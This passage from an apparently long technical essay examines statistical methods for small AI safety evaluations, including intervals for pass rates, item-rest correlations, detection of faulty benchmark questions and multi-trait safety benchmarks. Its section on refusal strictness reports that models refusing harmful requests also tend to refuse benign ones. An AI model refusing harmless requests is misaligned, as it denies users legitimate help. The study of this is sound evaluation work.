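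Qiu's estimate of ρ for the mathematics templates was 0.74. If the 30 invented prompts were five variants of each of six scenarios and had the same correlation, they would give about as much information as 7.6 independent prompts. The bound after a clean result would rise from 9.5% to about 33%. For programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from, ρ was only about 0.03, which would make the bound about 11%. An evaluator can estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same prompts. On the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect for a typical new system fairly well, and results from three did nearly as well.

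Repeated runs of the same prompts don't tighten the bound on the failure rate for new prompts. If the model passes all 100 runs of each of the 30 prompts, the evaluator can rule out an average failure rate above about 0.1%, but only for those 30 prompts.

### Intervals for small evaluations

Most evaluators who report an interval for a pass rate use p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed rate and N is the number of data points. This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the CLT with fewer than a few hundred data points.

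The interval fails most clearly when a model passes every prompt, because p̂(1 − p̂) is then zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies certainty about the true pass rate. If the model passes 28 of 30 prompts, the interval runs from 84% to an impossible 102%. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates and generated 200 datasets from each, at four sizes between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

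For independent pass/fail questions, they recommend two replacement intervals. The Wilson interval includes every possible true pass rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the true rate, not the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which pass rates are plausible before seeing the data. With a uniform prior, which treats all pass rates as equally likely, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. Both methods give about 89% to 100% for 30 passes out of 30 prompts, and about 79% to 98% for 28 passes.

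The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as the CLT intervals. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all the sample sizes they tried. They recommend a paired analysis for comparing two models on the same prompts, since some prompts are hard for both.

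Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior over four kinds of outcome when they analyse classifiers, and an evaluator could extend this method to the five possible scores on a 0 to 4 rubric. But this prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary answer at each score. If 30 answers all earned 4, the estimated mean would be 3.71, so the choice of prior matters with so few prompts.

### Bootstrapping the models

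None of these methods gives an interval for an item-rest correlation. The bootstrap is a popular way to get one without assuming normal scores. The evaluator draws eight models at random from the eight tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. After this has been done thousands of times, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

When an evaluation covers eight models, a bootstrap sample of them contains only about five different models on average, and no new ones. If all eight models share a quirk, every bootstrap sample shares it too. Resampling also cannot help with an item on which every model gets the same score.

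Bootstrap intervals can be very unreliable with few independent units. Qiu tested them for average scores, not correlations, by resampling whole templates or software projects and checking how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score. Coverage was 85% with ten mathematics templates. For the programming tasks, it was 91% with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples.

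Qiu got better results by estimating the variation between sources from other data. When the problems came from few sources, intervals for single-attempt scores that used such an estimate covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time. An evaluator with eight models could similarly use a large public set of responses to estimate how much models from the same company resemble each other. The interval would then reflect the uncertainty more accurately but would probably be wider.

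### Pooling items and assuming equal slopes

A hierarchical model uses all 30 items to improve the estimate for each one. It assumes that the items' true correlations vary around a common average, and it pulls each observed correlation towards that average, more strongly when the observed correlations are noisier.

Suppose the true correlations of the invented items average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 0.2 on Fisher's scale, so that most lie between −0.08 and 0.61. With eight models, the sampling variance on that scale is 1/5, or 0.20, while the variance between items is 0.04. Each estimate therefore keeps only a sixth of its distance from the average, since 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20) = 1/6. An observed correlation of −0.30 becomes an estimate of 0.20, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.51. With 60 models, the same observation would become −0.12.

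This prevents many false alarms, but it can hide real faults. Item B's −0.84 would become 0.05, because the model assumes the items form a single bell-shaped group with no outliers. A better assumption for finding faults might be that 10% of items are reversed, with a true correlation of −0.30, and the rest are sound, with a true correlation of 0.30. An observed correlation of −0.30 from eight models then raises the probability that an item is reversed from 10% to 22%, and item B's −0.84 raises it to 83%. If someone who had read the prompt first put the probability at 50%, an observed −0.30 would raise it to 72%.

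The evaluator cannot reliably learn from the same data how much the true correlations vary. The estimate would be the observed variance minus the sampling variance of 0.20. Even if the 30 items' errors were independent, the observed variance would have a standard error of about 0.06, more than the 0.04 that the evaluator is trying to measure. The errors are not independent, because all the correlations come from the same eight models. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a full Bayesian version that carries this uncertainty into the results, whereas the simpler empirical Bayes version uses only the best-supported value. With eight models, the full version would mostly give wide intervals that depend on the prior.

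A more drastic simplification is to give all items the same slope, as the Rasch model does, instead of estimating discrimination for each one. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that when data are limited, a simpler model can lead to a more dependable conclusion even if the model is slightly wrong.

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared equal and separate slopes on rubrics for open-ended answers about finance, health, law and general topics. It treated each rubric criterion as an item and divided the data into six blocks, each with between 254 and 2,142 criteria. Two blocks had 15 AI systems, three had only six, and the last had 1,314 legal answers of varying quality. The paper used two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Equal slopes did better on both measures in five blocks. On the legal answers, equal slopes did better on one measure and separate slopes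 on the other.

This shows that the data contained too little information to justify separate slopes, not that the criteria discriminate equally well. CalibratedRubric describes separate slopes as "poorly conditioned with roughly ten systems". Chen, Sun and colleagues fit separate slopes when selecting criteria, but with a prior that kept most slopes between about 0.4 and 2.7. They attribute the defensible gains on small leaderboards mainly to choosing criteria of suitable difficulty, not to recovering each criterion's discrimination. On one block with 15 systems, reaching a rank correlation of 0.95 with the reference ranking took 49 selected criteria, compared with 131 chosen at random.

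A more basic limitation for finding weak prompts is that the prior allows only positive slopes, so a reversed item cannot receive a negative one. It may instead have a low slope or fit the model poorly. If all slopes are set equal, poor fit is the only sign. An evaluator who uses either version to stabilise the models' scores should therefore check for reversed items separately.

### Simulated test takers

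Another possible remedy is to create more test takers by asking models to play different roles. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, using 793 multiple-choice reading questions from Cambridge English tests. Real students had already answered the questions, so each question's discrimination value was known. The researchers gave the questions to 42 models under four prompts: one with no role, and three that asked the model to answer as a learner of low, medium or high proficiency. This produced 168 simulated test takers.

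The item-rest correlations from these simulated test takers had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human values within each level of English, and 0.26 across all levels. They were more useful than asking a model to judge a question's discrimination directly, which gave a median rank correlation of 0.01 within levels. If reviewers checked the 20% of questions with the lowest simulated values, they would find about 41% of the questions that discriminated poorly among students. Only about a quarter of the questions they checked would be poor, roughly twice the rate from checking at random.

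Nearly all the useful information came from differences between models. Using one randomly chosen prompt per model gave a correlation of 0.21, close to the result for all 168 test takers. Using the four prompts with a single model gave an average correlation of −0.006. The roles barely changed accuracy, which was only 0.56 percentage points higher in the high-proficiency role than in the low-proficiency one. Only eight of the 42 models scored in the intended order across the three roles.

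The failure of the roles matters more here than the weak match with human values, because a safety evaluator wants to know how well a prompt separates models, not students. Telling a model to act as a careless assistant might change its answers to dangerous requests more than telling it to play a weak student changed its reading. But the evaluator would then be measuring how well a prompt detects that instruction, and a model told to be careless may behave quite differently from one whose training left it unsafe.

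## Experiments in finding faulty benchmark questions

Researchers have tested discrimination statistics on benchmark questions that experts judged faulty. The statistics put faulty questions near the top of a reviewer's list much more often than chance would. But most of the tests used dozens of models, and almost all the answers were scored as either right or wrong.

### Three signals and 88 known faults

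Truong and colleagues, who proved that sound items measuring one trait should not correlate negatively, also tested whether breaches of that rule lead to faulty questions. They took results from HELM, a public leaderboard of language models, and calculated three signals for each question. One is the item-total correlation. Another uses the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right-or-wrong result as a hidden continuous score that either reaches a threshold or falls short, and estimates how strongly the hidden scores on two questions are correlated. Each question gets the average of its tetrachoric correlations with all the others. The remaining signal, item scalability, compares a question's covariances with the size they could reach by chance:

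Z_j = √(n − 1) × Σ_k Cov(X_j, X_k) / √(Σ_k Var(X_j) Var(X_k))

Here n is the number of models, and both sums cover every question k except j.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Vendrow and colleagues had already revised it and marked 88 of its 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions using the results of 90 models, then counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would reach while working down the list. With any of the three signals, a reviewer would find the faulty questions faster than with two simpler measures, the variance of the models' answers and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among many raters. Neither of the simpler measures depends on whether the models that miss a question do well on the others.

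Each signal ranked many faulty questions near the top of its list and fewer further down, and the signals missed different faults. Truong and colleagues also combined the signals by voting, with each one flagging the 31% of questions it ranked most suspicious. Reviewing only the questions flagged by all three signals found more faults at first, but fewer in total, than reviewing those flagged by at least one. In a 30-prompt evaluation, each signal would flag about nine prompts, few enough for reviewers to read every flagged prompt regardless of how many signals flagged it.

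The list of 88 questions is incomplete, since an expert who followed the signals found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K. In a separate check that also counted grading errors, reviewers judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, about 28 of them only because of grading errors. For instance, the automated grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" on a question about the price of popsicles. If those 100 questions are typical, a sample of 50 GSM8K questions would include about 15 invalid ones, counting grading errors.

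All three signals can miss a grading fault that affects many questions. For example, if the grader wrongly rejects prices written as "$7.00", a model that uses this format loses marks on every affected question. Scores on those questions then correlate with one another and, if there are enough such questions, with the total score.

Correlations can fail badly when faults are common. In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models and 200 questions whose slopes ranged evenly from −1 to 1, so about half the questions favoured weaker models. Correlations found the reversed questions hardly better than chance, because the total score mixed sound and reversed questions about equally. Slopes from the two-parameter model did find them, but that model fits equally well if every slope and every trait level changes sign, so someone has to read a few questions to tell which half is reversed.

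### Fifty suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks

For the expert review, Truong and colleagues selected the 50 questions with the lowest average tetrachoric correlations from each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a native speaker reviewed the Thai ones, and a psychologist who specialises in maths assessment reviewed the maths ones. In the benchmark with the highest precision, 42 of the 50 selected questions (84%) had a fault. Stanford HAI's news article about the work, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), wrongly gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks.

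Some of the faults are indisputable. One answer key defines a parsimonious statistical model as one that "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of what the term means. In a Thai exam, scanning software apparently misread a seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

Other verdicts depend on the reviewer. An algebra question defines a new operation, written with an asterisk, and asks for the inverse of a. The keyed answer, (2 + a)\*−1, is right if its asterisk means ordinary multiplication and wrong if it means the new operation. The reviewer marked the answer key as incorrect, though "ambiguous" would fit better.

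The review's design probably made the signals look somewhat better than they are. According to the earlier draft, the experts who inspected the questions were co-authors. They read only flagged questions, so the review does not show how many faults they would have found in 50 questions chosen at random. On GSM8K, that number could have been as high as 15.

### AIR-Bench and the South Asian "bird"

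One of the nine benchmarks, AIR-Bench, tests safety. Its prompts ask for content that government regulations or company policies restrict. Truong and colleagues used the results of 41 models on 5,693 of these prompts, and one of the benchmark's original authors reviewed the 50 most suspicious. The 84% rate is the best of nine results, so an evaluator should not expect it from a safety benchmark.

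Many of the faults came from rewriting prompts in slang or dialect. One example is the earlier prompt about a scheming South Asian "bird", which AIR-Bench uses to test whether models produce negative stereotypes. Models that miss the slang get better safety scores on it, because a story about an actual bird is unlikely to stereotype any group of people. A model that recognises the slang has to write about a scheming woman, soften the character or refuse. If the models that miss the slang tend to have lower safety scores overall, the prompt's correlations will be low or negative.

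Another prompt asks for a story, told by a retired schoolmaster, in which villagers use "spicy lingo" at a council meeting. AIR-Bench classifies it as adult content, but the reviewer judged that the dialect had removed any harmful content to test. A third prompt, about older people courting young voters, was too garbled to evaluate.

The reviewer also found faults in the grading. For a prompt about how a family restaurant in Mumbai could record its takings digitally, any answer that mentioned consulting a professional passed, regardless of what else it included. Prompts about diabetes in pregnancy had strict rubrics even though the prompts had been cut off partway through.

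These examples suggest a different procedure for a small evaluation. Correlations help a reviewer decide where to start among 5,693 prompts, but a reviewer with 30 prompts can read them all, and would probably notice the garbled prompt and the spicy lingo without any statistics. The restaurant fault appears only when someone compares the answers with their grades, and the "bird" fault is much easier to see in the answers than in the prompt. An evaluator with 240 answers can check for both by reading the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

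The precision of the AIR-Bench review is also weak evidence about short tests, because the review covered only the 50 most extreme prompts, less than 1% of the benchmark. An evaluator who rereads the five most suspicious prompts in a 30-prompt test is reviewing about 17% of the test, and a larger share of those prompts may be sound.

### The number and variety of models

Truong and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with random subsets of the models. As the number of models rose, more of the 50 most suspicious questions turned out to be faulty, and the results varied less between subsets. In the draft, the subsets ranged from 20 to 90 models. With fewer models, the tetrachoric and scalability signals held up better than the alternatives, including the two-parameter slope.

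They also drew between 1 and 18 organisations at random and used all the models from each. Precision rose with the number of organisations, and also when they raised a limit on model size or moved a release-date cut-off later. They attribute these gains to more varied models, but each change also added models, so the trials do not separate variety from number. GSM8K's 90 models came from 18 organisations, so a draw of one organisation contained five models on average. Precision tended to be lowest in these single-organisation draws, which are the closest these trials come to a small evaluation.

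Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models, and updating the set every quarter. The invented evaluation has eight models from perhaps three companies.

### Signed isotonic R²

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a newer index, the signed isotonic R², which may provide more information from the same scores. It measures how well one item's scores predict another's when the relationship can be any rising curve. They reason that a model that does better on one item should tend to do better on any other item that measures the same trait, but that the relationship need not be linear.

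Suppose five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on item 1, and 0, 0, 3, 1 and 4 on item 2. The curve has to predict item 2's scores without ever falling as item 1's scores rise. The drop from 3 to 1 breaks that rule, so the method replaces both scores with their average, giving predictions of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 4. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared differences of item 2's scores from their mean add up to 13.2:

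R² = 1 − 2/13.2 = 0.85

A straight line would explain only 61% of the variance. The last step gives R² the sign of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is positive if models that score higher on one item usually score higher on the other. An item's overall index is the average of its signed R² with every other item, and reviewers start with the items that have the lowest index.

Hardy and colleagues intend the sign to identify reversed items, but the curve they define can only rise. If item 2's scale were reversed in the example, the best curve would be flat and R² would be zero, the same as for an unrelated item. Reversed items would get clearly negative values only if the program fitted a falling curve when tau is negative.

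The freedom to fit any rising curve also has a cost when there are few models, because the curve will fit some of the noise. If eight models all have different scores on the first item, and their scores on the second are unrelated and normally distributed, R² still averages about 0.25:

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) / 7 = 0.25

With 50 models, the average is about 0.07. This inflation affects all items similarly, so it may not change their order much, but it makes the values hard to interpret.

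Hardy and colleagues tested the index on three AI benchmarks and two human tests with known faults. They measured detection by the chance that a statistic ranks a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect detection scores 1.

| Statistic | High-school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Science pilot, 106 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
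| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| Average correlation with each other item | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Slope in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

The new index was clearly better than the item-rest correlation on high-school maths and in the science pilot. The two were nearly equal on GSM8K, and the item-rest correlation was slightly better on the five subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Most of the gain in maths came from comparing items one pair at a time, since an ordinary correlation scored 0.889 when used that way.

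The comparison hardly tests the curve because Hardy and colleagues' analysis treats answers as right or wrong, and a curve through two possible scores is the same as a straight line. For a positively related pair of questions, R² is then the squared correlation. With a rubric from 0 to 4, a curve could improve on a straight line, but it might also fit more noise.

The science pilot, with 20 items, is the closest of these tests in length to a small evaluation. Reviewers had flagged some of its items as ambiguous or off topic. Twenty items can form at most 100 pairs of one faulty and one sound item, so the gap between 0.896 and 0.983 comes from nine pairs or fewer. The pilot also had 13 times as many test takers as the invented evaluation. The other human test had 7,780 test takers and 31 items, one of them faulty. Most of the statistics, including the item-rest correlation, ranked the faulty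 item as the most suspicious.

All of these statistics may have scored too high at finding faulty questions in the AI benchmarks. Some of the fault labels came from the review by Truong and colleagues, in which experts read the questions with the lowest correlations. Faulty questions with ordinary correlations were therefore less likely to be labeled, and unlabeled questions counted as sound.

Even with a score of 0.87, a reviewer would have to read several sound prompts to find the faulty ones. If three of 30 prompts were faulty, an average of 3.5 of the 27 sound prompts would rank as more suspicious than any given faulty one.

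### Smaller samples and shorter tests

On each AI benchmark, Hardy and colleagues also ran 20 trials with 50 randomly chosen models and 200 items, and ranked more than 100 statistics by how well they detected faults. The signed isotonic R² had the best average rank, 12.7, compared with 50.7 for the item-rest correlation. The two-parameter slope came third, at 19.3, so it still worked reasonably well with 50 models.

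In a third experiment, Hardy and colleagues varied the test length from 8 to 512 items on GSM8K and MMLU. The signed isotonic R² again ranked first among the methods that compare items in pairs. That ranking pools all the lengths, so it does not establish that the index detects faults well in an eight-item test. Every test kept at least 40% of the original respondents, which would be about 36 models for GSM8K and 32 for MMLU if the datasets were the same size as in Truong and colleagues' study.

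Fisher's approximation gives a rough estimate of how well the item-rest correlation would find faulty items with fewer models. If sound items correlate with the rest of the test at 0.30 and faulty ones at zero, the item-rest correlation would rank a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one 98% of the time with 90 unrelated models, 93% with 50 and 69% with eight. The figure for eight is probably optimistic, since the actual score on GSM8K with about 90 models was 0.87, below the estimated 0.98.

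A low index, like a low correlation, does not show its cause, and Hardy and colleagues use it only to decide which items to review first. They also warn that the index can flag too many items when a test measures several traits, and recommend calculating it within groups of related items.

### Rubric-scored answers

Truong and colleagues used only answers scored as right or wrong, as Stanford AI Lab confirms in a summary of the work. This includes answers to AIR-Bench, even though its prompts ask for stories and advice. Pass-or-fail scoring loses the distinction between partly and fully safe answers, and Truong and colleagues did not test how well these signals would work with a rubric that keeps it.

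*BenchBench* (2026) tests how well language models write benchmark questions. A judge using a rubric scored about 22% of the answers to those questions. Two people checked 150 questions, 25 from each of six question-writing models. Models whose questions more often had negative discrimination also tended to write more questions with fatal flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.40. But with only six models, the 95% interval ran from −0.60 to 1.00.

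Flaws were also rare. At least one person saw a fatal flaw in only five of the 146 questions that both people labelled. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 because they agreed on just one of the five flaws. The study is too small to show whether negative discrimination identifies flawed questions when answers are scored with a rubric, and it compared rates between writers rather than comparing individual questions.

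### Publishing results for every item

A small evaluation tests only a few of the models that have answered safety prompts, and evaluators rarely publish detailed results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release each item, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores in a standard format. Every evaluation already produces this information, but most evaluators discard it after calculating the averages, so outsiders cannot check which items discriminate or what drives a score.

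*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that models' scores on a refusal benchmark had a correlation of 0.50 with their scores on questions from the American law school admission test. The answers to individual questions nevertheless fitted separate traits better than that correlation would suggest, a pattern that averages can hide.

OpenEval, the archive that accompanies the paper calling for item-level releases, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so even the smallest has more models than the invented evaluation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* provides a table from the benchmark-fault project that covers 180 models and 21,905 questions.

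An evaluator could add models from such archives to a small evaluation, but only for prompts those models have already answered. Three studies gave the same 30 suicide-related prompts to three, four and five models. If the three teams had graded the replies with one rubric and shared every score, the response matrix could have had up to 12 rows, one per model. For newly written prompts, an evaluator would still have to run more models. The archive could then provide those models' safety results on thousands of other prompts, which are a steadier basis for comparison than results on the other 29 prompts in the test.

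Borrowed models also go out of date. The highest-scoring models in Stanford AIMS Lab's table date from early 2025 or before, so every current model may pass a prompt that separates them.

The position paper discusses the objection that developers could train on published items, and asks for release only where it is legal and ethical. Some safety prompts and answers could also help people do harm. An evaluator could publish the scores and withhold the text, which would let others check the correlations but not add new models. Evaluators who want to add models to one another's tests would have to share the prompts privately and agree on how to grade the answers.

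## Safety benchmark data: several traits and items every model passes

An item-rest correlation is a fair check on a prompt only if the other prompts measure the same trait and the tested models differ on that trait. Large safety benchmarks often don't meet one of these conditions, and some meet neither.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models, ranging from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model one trait estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results, to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance in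 the estimates, two explained 69% and three 77%.

They call the main factor refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also did well on SORRY-Bench, a similar set, with a correlation of 0.89. Scores on both correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering 1,318 prompts that look harmful but are benign. So the models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

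The other factors are truthfulness and what the researchers call contextual harm. The evidence that contextual harm is a separate trait is weak. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight that score answers by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the individual answers directly, two traits did better than three on one standard criterion. They conclude firmly only that there are at least two traits, but even two are a problem for item discrimination.

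The earlier invented example had 20 withholding prompts and 10 harmless questions, with a correlation of −0.6 between the two traits. If that correlation is instead −0.72, the middle of the range for OR-Bench-Hard, each harmless question's item-rest correlation falls from −0.12 to −0.24, even though every prompt is sound. Harmless questions have negative item-rest correlations whenever they make up 13 or fewer of the 30 prompts. With 15 of each kind, all 30 prompts have an item-rest correlation of about 0.19, so the whole test looks weak. Separating the two kinds raises the correlation to 0.68.

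Averaging benchmarks that measure opposed traits also makes the ranking of models hard to reproduce from a few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to recover the resulting ranking from 25 well-chosen items. The recovered ranking correlated with the full one at 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is a good measure of how strict a model is, but a model could come top by refusing everything. An evaluator who chose the scoring direction that gave the most consistent results would therefore reward models for refusing harmless requests.

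A model that understands requests better could improve on both kinds of prompt. The trade-off may therefore be weaker among the newest models than across this very mixed group, but eight models are too few to test this.

### Copyright and reasoning

Prompts that all ask for something forbidden may still measure more than one trait. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed HELM Safety leaderboard results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Each prompt is a direct harmful request, a request set in a longer scenario, or a request to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models with one or more traits to the rest, and checked how well each statistical model predicted the hidden results.

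The best one-trait model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%, compared with about 77% for a model with a separate trait for each kind of prompt. The copyright trait was the most distinct, correlating at 0.45 with the trait for direct requests and 0.60 with the one for scenarios. Those two correlated with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. Without the copyright prompts, a second trait still improved the predictions in every trial, but only from about 75% to 76%. An evaluator could therefore reasonably combine direct requests and scenarios in one total, but should keep copyright separate.

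Two language models had scored these answers on a five-point rubric, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. They discarded the finer scores partly because even 81 models may be too few to estimate several thresholds per prompt reliably.

They also looked for prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models scored differently despite having the same estimated level of refusal overall. They found 13 such prompts when they treated all of HarmBench as measuring one trait, but only one when they treated each kind of prompt as measuring a separate trait. Mixing traits can thus make a prompt look biased towards one company. The narrower estimates may also have absorbed some real differences between the companies, since they were calculated from the same prompts being tested.

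*BenchMIRT*, a method that the non-profit research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, shows that some safety prompts measure reasoning. Ai2 analysed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, without giving the program these labels. The analysis found two main traits, one for safety and one for general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators commonly group with safety tests, aligned much more with reasoning. One of its questions concerns a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by mixing up the two. HarmBench's copyright prompts were much less aligned with safety than its other prompts were, which agrees with Stewart and colleagues' result.

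Performance on the harmless prompts in another benchmark, WildJailbreak, was also associated with reasoning. This could be consistent with the finding that answering harmless requests and refusing strictly are opposite ends of one scale. A model needs some understanding to see that an alarming question is harmless, and it also needs to be willing to answer. The two analyses used different benchmarks, and only Ai2's included reasoning tests that could reveal the role of understanding.

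Reasoning can make a prompt's discrimination look better or worse than it should. Suppose 29 prompts measure safety, with trait and noise variances of 1 each. A thirtieth prompt of the same kind has an item-rest correlation of 0.70. A prompt that rewards reasoning as much as safety gets 0.74 if the two traits correlate at 0.5 across the models, so the contaminated prompt looks better. *Item discrimination: When more is worse*, a psychometrics paper, describes this pattern in tests for people, where very high discrimination can be a symptom of a second, unwanted trait that rises with the intended one.

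If safety and reasoning correlate at −0.5 instead, the same prompt gets 0.35. In Ai2's scoring of the WMDP benchmark, models with stronger reasoning got lower scores. The benchmark tests dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and a model does well by refusing or failing to provide it.

### Short tests drawn from thousands of items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built very short tests that ranked models well. They chose 25 items for each of their three traits and tested them on models they had not used to choose the items.

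| Trait | Rank correlation with full results, 25 chosen items | Same, 25 random items | Reduction in error from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 | 24% |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 | 15% |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 | 3% |

They had even shorter tests for single benchmarks. In an adaptive test, a program chooses each question according to the model's answers so far. It looks for the item with the most information about a model at the current trait estimate θ, which in the two-parameter model is:

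I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

Here a is the item's slope and P(θ) is the chance of passing. Information is highest when the model is as likely to pass as to fail, and it rises with the square of the slope. About ten adaptively chosen items reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 and 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage disappears as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi et al., 2026), an earlier study of six safety benchmarks, also used adaptive testing to recover full rankings at less than a fifth of the usual cost.

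These results do not show that 30 newly written prompts would work. The researchers selected items for the short tests from a pool of 5,067, using the answers of roughly 100 models or more. Even the randomly chosen items came from that pool, and the researchers used the same models' results to convert scores on them into estimates of the full score. They judged the short tests by agreement with the long benchmark, so any fault that runs through the long benchmark would carry over unnoticed. The models also ranged from very small to very large, which makes them easier to rank than eight leading models.

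In a check of their method that is more relevant to small evaluations, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models into two halves, found the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half, and estimated the same items' slopes in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Priors that discouraged extreme slopes raised these figures to 68% and 76%. So even with dozens of models, much of the best items' apparent discrimination was due to chance. An evaluator who picked the best of 30 prompts using results from eight models should expect a larger drop.

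### Prompts that every model passes

Before fitting their statistical models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all the AI models got the same result. In their online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they call such items "useless". These items can't help tell the tested models apart, but they are often useful in a safety evaluation. The issue will keep coming up because models now pass nearly every item on many older safety tests. Stewart and colleagues began with four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety but could analyse only HarmBench, because the average pass rate on each of the others was between 92% and 94%.

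Educators met the same problem in the 1950s. According to James Popham in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), the psychologist Robert Glaser and others developed step-by-step teaching materials and revised them until almost every student succeeded. The scores bunched together at the top, and comparing students with one another became pointless. In 1963 Glaser proposed comparing each student with a criterion instead. In 1969 Popham and his colleague Husek published an article on what this meant for test design. According to Livingston's *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (1980), they pointed out that much of traditional test theory worked poorly for such tests. Item discrimination is an obvious example, because a question that all students answer correctly can help show that they have learned something even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

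The same argument applies to safety. Suppose a prompt asks for a nerve agent recipe and all eight models refuse, so the prompt has no discrimination. A model that answered it would be more alarming than one that failed any other prompt in the test, but an evaluator who had deleted the prompt would not detect that failure.

Deleting prompts that every model passes also changes what the score means. "Criterion" has had two senses since Glaser's article: a required level of performance, and a described body of skills or knowledge. Popham prefers the second and gives the example of a spelling test that samples from 250 hard words. A student's score estimates how many of the 250 the student can spell. Similarly, 30 prompts might sample a described range of dangerous requests, and a model that passes 24 of them has an estimated pass rate of 80% on that range. If the evaluator drops 12 prompts because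 every model passed them, the same model has passed 12 of 18, or 67%, which no longer estimates its pass rate on the original range.

Woodson argues in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* that an item may show no variation in one sample of test takers but must vary in the population for which the test was designed. This is a weak point in the defence of prompts that every model passes, because an item that nobody could fail gives no evidence about anyone. A request for help with "something evil" may be so vague that no answer could be dangerous, and passing it would then show nothing about a model's safety. The first chatbots tested declined all of the riskiest of the 30 suicide-related prompts, but newer models sometimes answered them, so those prompts could detect a failure even when every model passed.

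The information formula quantifies Woodson's point. Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, proposed judging an item by its information at the score that counts as mastery, regardless of the current test takers' trait levels. Suppose the minimum acceptable trait level is −2, and a hypothetical prompt has a difficulty of −2 and a slope of 2. If eight models have trait levels of 0 or above, the chance that all eight pass is at least 86%, so their results will usually show no spread. The prompt's information is 0.07 for a model at 0 and 1.0 for a model at −2. It therefore provides very little information about how these eight models differ, but it is about 14 times as informative about a model at the minimum acceptable level as about one at 0.

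An evaluator cannot estimate an item's difficulty and slope from eight passes. The nerve-agent prompt and the vague one produce identical columns of 4s, so the evaluator needs to test a model that should fail in order to tell them apart.

### Comparing models that ought to differ

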